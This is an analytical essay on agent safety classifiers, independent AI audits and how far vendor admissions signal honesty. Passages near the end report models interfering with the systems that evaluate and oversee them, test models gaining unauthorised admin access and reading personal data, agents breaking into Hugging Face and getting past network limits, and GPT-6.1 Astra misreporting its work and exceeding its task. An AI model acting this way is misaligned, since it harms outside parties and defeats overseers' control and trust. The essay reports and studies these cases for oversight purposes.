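The 52 cases were full of such problems because they came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The selection also leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed. Ji and colleagues deliberately increased the ambiguity. They also counted actions that never reached the classifier, mostly edits inside the project folder, which made up 36.8% of the total. On the 160 actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. The researchers do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's, because the workload is so different.

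The overall miss rate in use is a weighted average:

M = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …

where m is the miss rate for one kind of dangerous action and w is that kind's share of all dangerous actions. Suppose that 90% of dangerous actions resemble the testers' commands and 10% resemble the ambiguous tasks. The overall rate is then 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 81%, or about 18%. With an even split it would be 46%. Anthropic's posts do not report the mix, so none of the published rates can stand for a customer's own risk. Anthropic acknowledges this for Apollo's attacks, and writes that the 7% "should not be taken as the miss rate on real traffic".

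The interval around the 17% is wide enough to include the 11% from the tester study, so the difference between the two results may be due to chance. The March figures may also not hold for the current product, because they come from a classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic's documentation now lists Sonnet 5 as the default. Customers would learn more if the company ran each new version on the old cases and published the results side by side.

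### Whether a tired user is the right comparison

Given the 17%, Anthropic's March post judged the classifier a substantial improvement for users who had turned off every check, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully approved every action. The August evidence suggests that few people are that careful, at least when they face dozens of prompts. It does not show that the classifier is better than a careful reviewer, and the 52 cases include actions that an attentive employee had refused.

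Sceptics can fairly say that it is easy to do better than a user who has stopped reading prompts. Anthropic designed the prompts that wore its users out, so its own product is partly responsible for the poor performance of manual review. A stricter test would compare auto mode with better alternatives, such as Anthropic's own sandbox, which needs far fewer prompts, so people might read them more carefully. But the fresh testers' catch rate of 17% is a reason to doubt that fewer prompts would be enough.

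The same caution applies to criticism of auto mode. The 81% miss rate that Ji and colleagues report on ambiguous tasks describes only the classifier, and people approving the same actions might have missed as many. Refuting the comparative claim requires measuring people as well.

A better check can still lead to more harm if people use the agent more because of it. Expected harm is roughly

H = N × m × D

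where N is the number of dangerous actions the agent attempts, m is the share that gets through and D is the average damage. In the tester study m fell from 86.4% to 11%, so N would have to grow almost eightfold before total harm returned to its old level. Anthropic says that teams using auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, which is far below that. But completed changes are only a rough guide to dangerous attempts, and D may rise as well if people give an unattended agent access to more valuable systems.

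For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic writes, "we still recommend reviewing Claude's actions yourself" rather than relying on auto mode. People in one study approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown, but the advice makes sense if reviews are rare and deliberate, rather than one of dozens of prompts in an afternoon. Customers can arrange this by listing the commands that auto mode must ask the user to confirm. To rule out a command entirely, they need a rule that always blocks it. The classifier also respects restrictions that the user types into the conversation, but Anthropic warns that it can lose them when a long conversation is shortened.

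The evidence therefore supports the fairly strong but narrow claim that auto mode stops more clearly dangerous commands than typical users do when they approve routine prompts. Cat Wu went further, claiming that the company had dealt with nearly every attack. No attack succeeded in a commissioned prompt injection test, but the classifier still missed 7% of Apollo's attacks after Anthropic had improved it.

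### From research preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the product on 24 March as a research preview for one business plan, and recommended using it in isolated environments. It became generally available on 10 July. *PSA* (Hall, 2026) reported that the new default took effect on 14 August for individual subscribers and small teams. Large organisations and customers who reach Claude through cloud providers still had to opt in, to give their administrators time to review the change. The August announcement doesn't repeat the advice about isolated environments.

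By 12 November, auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Automated runs started from a script or through Anthropic's developer kit begin in Manual mode, as do sessions in organisations with settings for American health-privacy law. Nobody is at the keyboard during an automated run, so Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the customer has allowed it in advance. Anthropic says in its current documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

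The company has also extended auto mode beyond coding. On 21 October, Anthropic (2026) listed it as on by default in Claude Science, where it lets the product run code and use connected services without asking at every step. The next day, the company added a note to the August announcement saying that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps for individual subscribers and teams the following week. The note also says that the announcement's data is "specifically for Claude Code". People who use Claude for office work may be worse than developers at spotting dangerous actions, which would strengthen the case for a classifier. But the tester study covers only commands in a coding tool and gives no miss rate for emails or shared documents.

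## The case for relying on independent review

Almost all the evidence about auto mode reached the public through Anthropic, so a reader who doubts a figure such as Apollo's 7% has nowhere else to look it up. People who trust only independent review think this problem would remain no matter how honest and careful the company's staff were.

### What a sincere company still controls

A company that tests its own product chooses which attacks to try, when to stop and which results to publish. Its staff can make each choice in good faith and still report a figure that makes the product look safer than it is. Suppose a safeguard lets 10% of attacks through, and engineers test it with 50 attacks at a time. By luck alone, a batch will show a rate of 4% or lower about 11% of the time. If the engineers make small adjustments that have no effect and test again after each one, they have about a 45%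 chance of seeing such a result at least once in five batches. They would probably stop there, believing that the last adjustment had worked.

Outsiders also see only what a company publishes. Anthropic and OpenAI may have had good reasons for leaving figures out of their posts on auto mode and Atlas, but outsiders can't judge those reasons without knowing what else the companies measured.

Brundage and colleagues add that people who work closely together may stop voicing doubts, and that the company deciding whether a product is safe also wants to release it. This can push safety teams to narrow the scope of a test or approve a release early. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a case in which commercial pressure overrode safety under a system that let the manufacturer do much of its own certification. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) compares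 a developer that evaluates its own product with a company that audits its own accounts. OpenAI partly agrees, describing outside assessment as a protection against "self-confirmation".

The argument shows only that a company's word is not enough, and its claims may still be true. If a company published everything needed to rerun a test, anyone could check the result, and the company's motives would matter much less. But the developers' reports Reuel and colleagues examined included none of the basic settings, and companies have to keep some details secret, such as attacks that still work. Customers therefore need someone to examine those details for them.

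The people who make this case also stand to gain from it. Goldfarb and colleagues write for Forum AI, a firm that builds evaluation systems, and Brundage's co-authors include staff of Apollo Research, Transluce and METR, which carry out outside reviews.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues write that, at the end of 2025, outside reviews were one-off and mostly covered what a model can do rather than the filters, permissions and working practices around it. Some system cards did not name the testers. To help readers tell a light review from a thorough one, their paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

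An AAL-1 audit examines one system over a few weeks or months and would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000. The auditors can test several versions of the model, turn its safety classifiers on and off, and read a limited amount of internal material. A reader can conclude that they found no glaring problem with standard methods. The auditors take most of the company's statements on trust, so they would miss deliberate concealment or a gap between written policy and actual practice. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk (the danger that a model might undermine the people using it) among the first AAL-1 audits. For that review, METR (2025) received unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees.

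AAL-2 audits take several months, cost $1 million or more, and rest mainly on evidence the auditors gather themselves. The auditors rerun a sample of the company's own tests, interview staff in several departments, and check that the model they examined is the one customers receive. A reader can then conclude that the company ran the sampled tests as described and did not publish only favourable results. The auditors could still miss problems in areas they did not sample, or a long-running effort to hide something. Brundage and colleagues expected this level to become feasible in early to mid-2026. Most customers want to know whether a company measured its published failure rate fairly on the product it sells, and an audit at this level would tell them.

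At AAL-3, auditors stay for years, can examine any system or decision, and can read internal communications about safety. Someone other than the audited company pays them. Readers can treat their conclusions as highly likely to be true, including that the company has no undisclosed large training runs. A reader who suspects the company of exploiting every opportunity to cheat would still not rely on an AAL-3 audit when the stakes are very high.

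AAL-4 is meant for that reader. Several independently selected teams would inspect sites at short notice, check the computing hardware for tampering, and offer rewards to employees who report hidden activity. This approach is based on how arms control treaties are verified, and governments would probably have to take part. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 would be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. They estimate, with great uncertainty, that either would cost several million dollars a year.

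### Who pays the reviewer

A reviewer who hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, even if the current fee does not depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting failures at Enron and Wirecard as a warning about auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that measured how much auditors' dependence on the companies they audit can distort their reports. Gujarat already required many industrial plants to submit an annual pollution audit by an outside firm, but each plant chose and paid its auditor. The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 plants, selected at random. These plants were randomly assigned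 an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central fund. In the second year of the two-year experiment, these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. Independent engineers remeasured the same emissions at a random sample of plants.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported that a reading met the legal limit 29% of the time, and many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to make such a false report. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

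The experiment changed the choice of auditor, the source of the fee and the checking at once, so it cannot show how much the source of the fee mattered by itself. Emissions are also easier to measure twice than an agent's security, because the agent's model and filters may have changed before a second team tests it. An equivalent scheme for AI would need a body to assign reviewers, a common fund to pay them, and a second team to repeat some of the tests on the same version of the product.

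No such scheme governs the reviews described here. METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. It therefore still depends on the companies' willingness to grant that access. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly to evaluate it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that a reviewer working inside an AI company should have no other significant business with it.

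### Access, time and the right to publish

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Three outside researchers investigated, two from METR and one from another nonprofit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they initially had two days on site and eventually had six. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they rated in their own report as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, which is a reason to read the article's commentary with care, but the researchers made the admission about the AI agents in their own report.

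A favourable review is weaker evidence when the company under review can block its publication. METR (2026) opened its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. Even if every post published under such terms is honest, the published reviews may look better than the full set, because the company can hold back the worst ones. A reader also cannot learn anything from the absence of a published review.

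A company can protect real secrets without a veto over what reviewers publish. In a review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) commented on all five passages that Anthropic had blacked out. It judged that disclosing them would have harmed the company somewhat without adding much to the public's understanding of the risk, and it suggested a more accurate label for one of them. Reviewers with inside access also publish criticism. For example, METR (2026) wrote that part of another Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion.

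Reviews also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a certificate to lapse when the product changes significantly. Current reviews do not keep up well with such changes. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report on 20 October and 5 November, roughly two to three months after the report. Auto mode's classifier moved to a newer model within the year, so a review that slow might describe a version few customers still use.

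### From written promises to reviewers on site

Until 2026, most companies' promises about outside checks were in their safety frameworks, which describe how developers will identify and limit severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that combined the best commitments among the twelve would have scored 54%, so the low scores do not simply reflect an impossible standard. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, in which a separate team within the company checks the others' work. The scores measure what the documents promise, and a company may do more or less than that.

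In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access". Later that month Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord and agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported. The phrase does not specify what the auditor may see, how long the work should last or who decides what to publish.

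Under terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR researchers received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto publication. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Reviewers in Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still need its approval to publish, so "evaluated by an outside organisation" can describe very different arrangements at the same company.

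OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

| Reviewer at OpenAI | Subject | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour (actions the developer did not intend) in the largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
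| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as intended | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These terms fall short of what Altman promised. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Reviewers cannot read the company's internal messages. If an employee contacts the Apollo team and OpenAI has not approved that employee in advance, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research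 group Nightingale, told the station that employees help reviewers find their own blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that reviewers can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Apollo secured some protection against suppression. OpenAI cannot request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

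For someone choosing an agent, the more serious limit is what the assessments cover. OpenAI says its first assessments concern models during training and internal use. As described, none of the four tests how often a hostile web page can hijack the product that customers buy.

The Accord is voluntary, and companies admitted reviewers by choice. Their agreements with reviewers don't appear to give outsiders any right to insist that the work continue. As of December 2026, OpenAI's programme is only weeks old, and a broader assessment by Transluce is planned for early 2027. But the law already binds companies to some of what they write about safety. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is still unclear what counts as a violation. Companies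 that sign the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act must give the EU AI Office frameworks that meet specified criteria.

A company can be required to publish a policy without having to admit an auditor, and a vague policy gives an auditor little to check. Many frameworks say that a company "may consider" an important step, such as pausing development. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments begin by demanding audits of the AI systems they buy, especially for health and defence. They acknowledge that this would not cover developers that do not sell to governments.

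### The limits of outsiders

Company staff already know a system's history, its odd configurations and which tests failed last month, while outside reviewers have to learn all this quickly. Evaluation is difficult even with good access. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that test results are hard to extend beyond the settings in which researchers obtained them. These difficulties are a reason for outside reviewers to work with company staff, who can explain the system but should not decide the conclusions. Outsiders can also bring skills the company lacks. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that US government testers found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent.

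The shortage of reviewers is harder to answer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of the METR team that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents, and would treat its findings as those of a pilot. The same few organisations also review several companies. METR has people at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo tested auto mode for Anthropic before it joined OpenAI's programme. If one of them tends to miss a kind of problem, several companies' reviews may miss it too.

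Training more auditors will take time, and many people with the right skills own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would let these people contribute specialised work if they disclose their holdings, but would bar them from leading an audit. They also warn that small audit firms may refuse to audit the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits, and propose limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice.

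Giving outside reviewers access can itself create security problems. Testers sometimes need a model with weakened safeguards to see the worst it could do. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended boundaries of tests at two outside testing partners. An attacker could also reach a company's secrets through a reviewer's computer. Auditors can reduce these risks by working on the company's premises or inside isolated computing environments, as due diligence teams do in company mergers. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute to try out an environment that protects both the company and the auditor, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

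Security rules can also discourage staff from speaking to reviewers. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whichever account is right, that fear would make independent review harder, because reviewers depend on people who will tell them where to look.

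A certificate may also lead customers to believe that auditors checked more than they did. Financial auditors have long faced a similar gap, because the public tends to believe that an audit guarantees there was no fraud, while auditors promise less. In AI the gap could be wider. Brundage and colleagues concede that work at AAL-1 would not count as an audit under the standards of some other fields. A favourable finding about one well-defended product could also mislead buyers of a weaker one from the same company. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its level of assurance, what the auditors left out, and any access the company refused. METR has already had to correct an exaggerated impression of its role. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it explained that its early work with Anthropic and OpenAI had consisted of informal pilots, and that it did not yet have formal arrangements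 with guaranteed access.

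## Whether an admission of weakness is a sign of honesty

METR had little to gain by saying that its early audits were only informal pilots, which is a reason to believe it. But a company can gain a lot by admitting a weakness in its own product. Skeptics argue that a careless company would admit weaknesses as readily as a careful one, so customers can't use an admission to tell which kind of company they are dealing with.

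### What a company gains by admitting a flaw

OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved shows how admitting a weakness can serve a company's interests. If a browser agent sends a customer's money to a thief, the customer will find it harder to blame OpenAI, in public or in court, after such a warning. The admission also makes releasing the agent look reasonable, because a company that waited for a complete fix might wait for ever. It also revealed almost nothing new, since the problem dates from at least GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, had already warned about it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*.

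The Decoder objects most to OpenAI's comparison with online scams. Scams exploit inattention, trust and haste, and people can learn to resist them, but prompt injection exploits the way the model works, which no user can change. The article therefore holds OpenAI responsible for finding a technical fix. On this view, the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, or at least suggests that it is acceptable for agents to fall for scams because people do too and still use the internet.

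The criticism is right about who can change the model, but the requested fix may not exist. OpenAI can still limit the damage when the model fails, and its default settings largely determine whether that job falls to the company or to users. If OpenAI only advises users to browse logged out, each user has to remember to do it. Making logged-out browsing the default for every task that doesn't need an account would also protect users who forget, though it would make the product less convenient and might lose OpenAI some customers. OpenAI later described a partial step of this kind, a ChatGPT mechanism that blocks some transfers of private information or asks the user first.

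Sceptics also fear that a company can look safe without being safe. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, is named after the practice of presenting an improvement in a model's general ability as an improvement in safety. *Safetywashing* compared safety benchmark scores with general ability across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores rose closely with general ability and with the computing power used in training, so a company could report better safety results by building a larger model. Ren and colleagues would count something as safety research only if researchers can measure it separately from general ability.

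Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) found further technical and conceptual shortcomings in a later review of 210 benchmarks, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* They want designers to work out what their benchmarks cannot measure as well as what they can, and to use more robust estimates of probability.

Although an admission is bad news about the product, a vague one can serve the same purpose as safetywashing if it makes the company look careful and tells the reader nothing. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face whose files anyone can copy and run. Of these, 498 came with a model card, a document describing the model, and 376 had fields specifically about safety. The safety sections often contained only broad disclaimers, such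 as that the model "may generate harmful content", and did not describe how anyone had tested the model, what failures the tests had found, or which attacks weakened its safeguards.

Chae and colleagues also counted safety-related terms in each card. The count depended mainly on which company had made the model, and the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. Counting words is a crude measure of disclosure, but the result provides no evidence that users prefer models whose developers tell them more.

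### Why some admissions deserve belief

Courts have long given weight to statements that harm the person who makes them. The US Federal Rules of Evidence, for example, allow a statement by someone who cannot testify if it was so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true. By this reasoning, a company deserves little extra trust when it admits that its agent can fail in a way that every competitor's agent can too, because the admission does it little harm.

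Publishing an attack success rate is riskier for a company than admitting a weakness in general terms. The Decoder's article cited Anthropic's finding that targeted attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded more than three times in ten, and called this rate unacceptable for agents that handle transactions. In the large public competition described earlier, the same model had the lowest attack success rate of all, at 0.5%. The two figures come from different tests, but the higher one gave critics something to quote against the most resistant model in the competition. OpenAI had published no rate for Atlas, so critics had none to quote. Publishing a rate despite expecting such criticism is better evidence of honesty than a general admission.

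### When to read silence as bad news

Economists have a reason to think that even dishonest companies will reveal their weaknesses. Suppose vendors' attack success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, and each vendor knows its own rate and can prove it. If nobody publishes, buyers assume the average, 10%, so every vendor with a lower rate gains by publishing. Buyers then work out that the remaining vendors' rates must be between 10% and 20% and assume 15%, so vendors with rates between 10% and 15% publish too. The assumed rate for the rest rises to 17.5%, and the process continues until only the worst vendor has nothing to gain by publishing. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published versions of this argument in 1981. It works even if buyers trust no one, as long as they assume the worst of a vendor that doesn't publish.

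The argument depends on buyers being able to verify published results, which they seldom can for LLM products. Reuel and colleagues found that when more than one organisation had reported the same measure, the results differed by more than their 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Buyers who cannot verify a good figure have less reason to penalise a vendor for not publishing one.

Buyers can infer a bad result from a vendor's silence only if they know the vendor has results to withhold. A vendor that never tested its product against adaptive attackers has no bad result to disclose, and buyers can't tell it from one that tested and kept quiet. This may encourage vendors not to test. The inference is also less reliable when disclosure could do harm, since a vendor with a good product may hold back details that would help attackers.

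Finally, buyers have to notice when a company leaves something out. Reuel and colleagues point out that readers cannot tell what a report omits, partly because developers publish inconsistent sets of results. Even in simple settings, people infer too little from silence. In a laboratory game described in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one player saw a number and could either reveal it truthfully or stay silent, and the other had to guess it. Players with low numbers often stayed silent and benefited, because the others guessed too high.

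A vendor's silence about its LLM product's security is therefore a bad sign mainly when several other vendors have published results on a test that it could easily run too. Silence can also count against a vendor that has clearly measured something but not published the result. OpenAI reported "early promise" from its work on Atlas, so it presumably had some measure of progress. Publishing one attack success rate from before the update and one from after would have told attackers little, so secrecy is a weak explanation for leaving them out.

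### Statements that cost nothing

Companies also make many statements that nobody can verify and that cost nothing to make, which economists call cheap talk. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such statements can convey in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their main example, a sender knows a number between 0 and 1, and a receiver tries to guess it. The sender wants the guess to exceed the number by a fixed amount, b. The receiver knows this and discounts any precise claim. When b is 0.1, the most the sender can credibly convey is whether the number lies above or below 0.3. When b reaches 0.25, the sender can convey nothing.

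When a vendor wants to exaggerate a product's security, statements that are easy to make give customers at best a rough indication of how secure it is. Such statements are more informative when the vendor and the customer want the same thing. OpenAI and its users both want to keep an agent from emptying someone's bank account, so OpenAI's advice to log in only where necessary is believable even though it is easy to give. Their interests differ on whether customers should use the agent at all, so easily given reassurance on that question deserves much less weight.

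People often give an admission of weakness more credit than it deserves. Settle and Golden's *Attribution Theory and Advertiser Credibility* (1974) compared advertisements that claimed a product was superior in every feature with others that conceded some less important features. Readers had more confidence in the remaining claims when the advertisement conceded something. Martin Eisend's *Two-Sided Advertising* (2006) combined the results of many such experiments and found that advertisers generally seem more credible when they mention a drawback. The researchers usually wrote these messages themselves, so the concessions raised trust even though the source was no more honest. A vendor can gain trust in the same way by admitting a flaw that customers don't care about or already know about.

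Admitting a weakness may even make people behave worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with the help of advisers who earned more when the estimates were high. Advisers who had to disclose this arrangement inflated their advice more than those who did not. The people they advised allowed for the bias, but not enough, and did worse than people who were not told about it. The experiment tested students rather than companies, but it gives some support to the worry that a warning can serve as an excuse.

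### How far an admission should change a customer's mind

Bayes' rule gives a way to work out what an admission is worth. The customer starts with some odds that a vendor is careful and multiplies them by the ratio between how often careful and careless vendors make that admission:

odds after = odds before × (share of careful vendors who admit it ÷ share of careless vendors who admit it)

Suppose a customer thinks a vendor is equally likely to be careful or careless. If 80% of careful vendors and 40% of careless ones publish a limitation, careful vendors are twice as likely to publish one, so seeing one raises the chance that the vendor is careful from 50% to 67%. The 80% and 40% figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often either kind of vendor publishes limitations.

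| What the vendor publishes | Careful vendors who do | Careless vendors who do | Chance of a careful vendor if it publishes | Chance if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A limitation that some vendors leave out | 80% | 40% | 67% | 25% |
| A concession that nearly everyone makes | 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| A specific and costly disclosure | 30% | 3% | 91% | 42% |

An admission of weakness that nearly every vendor makes is almost worthless as evidence of honesty, though a vendor that won't make even that admission should cause some concern. An admission that is specific and damaging to the vendor is strong evidence of honesty. Most careful vendors don't make one, so a customer shouldn't hold its absence heavily against a vendor.

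If vendors learn that customers reward costly disclosures, and 15% of careless vendors begin to make them instead of 3%, the chance that a disclosing vendor is careful falls from 91% to 67%. If the rate stays at 3%, a customer who initially gave a vendor only a 20% chance of being careful would raise that estimate to 71% after a costly disclosure.

Even if admitting a weakness is a sign of honesty, it doesn't make the product secure. A company that reports that a third of attacks on its agent succeeded has given customers a reason to trust its next report, but the same result is a reason not to give the agent access to a bank account. Customers who confuse trust in the vendor with trust in the product may feel safer after reading that the product is vulnerable.

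### Anthropic's list of risks

Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed a registration statement for its share offering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A week later it submitted *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*. American law lets investors sue if such a document misstates or omits something important, and the company can be liable even for an innocent mistake. The SEC discourages companies from listing risks that would apply to any business, but listing an unnecessary risk harms a company far less than omitting a real one. Careful and careless companies will both produce long lists, so the length of Anthropic's list belongs near the second row of the table.

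Many of the entries put Anthropic at little disadvantage, because its competitors could say the same. It told investors that an accident with another company's AI could bring public backlash and regulation on the whole industry, as Boston 25 News reported. It also wrote that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, may be able to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident, according to CBS News. The insurance warning still helps a customer or an injured bystander, who would otherwise assume that someone could pay.

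According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research*, Anthropic disclosed that its monitoring does not cover every internal and external use of its models and may miss subtle misbehaviour. It also reported incidents in which models, including its own, had tried to interfere with the systems that evaluate, grade or oversee them, and others in which the models doing the assessing had misbehaved. Such behaviour could make a model look safer than it is. This weakens some of Anthropic's evidence, since the company used a model to grade real work sessions when it argued that auto mode was safer than manual approval. It is hard to see what Anthropic gains from these admissions except protection from lawsuits.

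NDTV Profit reported that Anthropic told investors that how thoroughly it verifies customers depends on how they access its models. That is awkward to publish, because malicious users can learn from it that some routes are easier than others.

In the most detailed passage that IBTimes UK reported, four models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. They worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours. One early model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic informed those affected and suspended some of its evaluations and riskier training.

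This passage shows that a company can be specific and still choose a favourable account. Anthropic attributed the error to an outside testing partner and said it had found no evidence of the models trying to evade oversight. It had already told the public about incidents of this kind before the filing, so the passage contained less new information than its detail suggests. Anthropic may have had little choice but to include it, because a company may be misleading investors if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. The details are still useful because the company would face legal trouble if they were false.

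Some readers thought Anthropic had admitted too little. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions the danger to humanity only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, and plays down its willingness to pay for safety. He suspects it wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. His complaint is consistent with a legal incentive to list every risk, because mentioning a risk once goes a long way towards meeting the duty to disclose it, and the company can still choose how much to emphasize it.

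Public statements by staff can make it harder for a company to understate a risk. The State of AI, a news site, noted that if Anthropic played down the danger in a filing, it would contradict one of its own alignment leads, who had described a far worse outcome under his own name. The site also argues that securities law has no settled language for such an outcome, because the law treats financial loss as the worst an investor can suffer. Even a scrupulous lawyer might therefore struggle to say how large this risk is.

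### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

A company can also show that it takes a weakness seriously by giving up something it wanted. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to bring out in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and had sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the task the user had authorised without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

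The decision had real drawbacks for OpenAI. The model had become better at finishing complex work without giving up early, and Jain said it is difficult to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. OpenAI also cancelled the release a day before its annual developer conference, where it would normally want to show something new. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* calls it a rare case of a major developer shelving a model for safety reasons.

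The reason OpenAI gave was also unflattering, since few customers will be impressed to hear that a model overstepped its instructions and misreported its work. By contrast, a company that says a model is too powerful to release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, advertises the model at the same time.

The signal is weaker, however, because a careless company might also have cancelled the launch. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misdescribes the result is a poor product, and customers would soon have noticed. OpenAI was also under scrutiny after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and days earlier it had halted some training after another agent got past its network restrictions, so even a careless company in its position might have wanted to avoid another scandal. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 30% of careful vendors and 10% of careless ones would have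 cancelled. A customer starting from even odds would then put the chance that OpenAI is careful at 75%, compared with 91% for a disclosure that careless vendors almost never make.

The decision also turned out to delay OpenAI by only seven weeks. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, days before Anthropic's expected stock-market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It could keep selling the earlier GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. Seven weeks matter in a close race, but OpenAI would have given up much more by abandoning the model for good. The short delay doesn't show that the decision was insincere, because a company that can fix a problem in seven weeks has no reason to wait longer.

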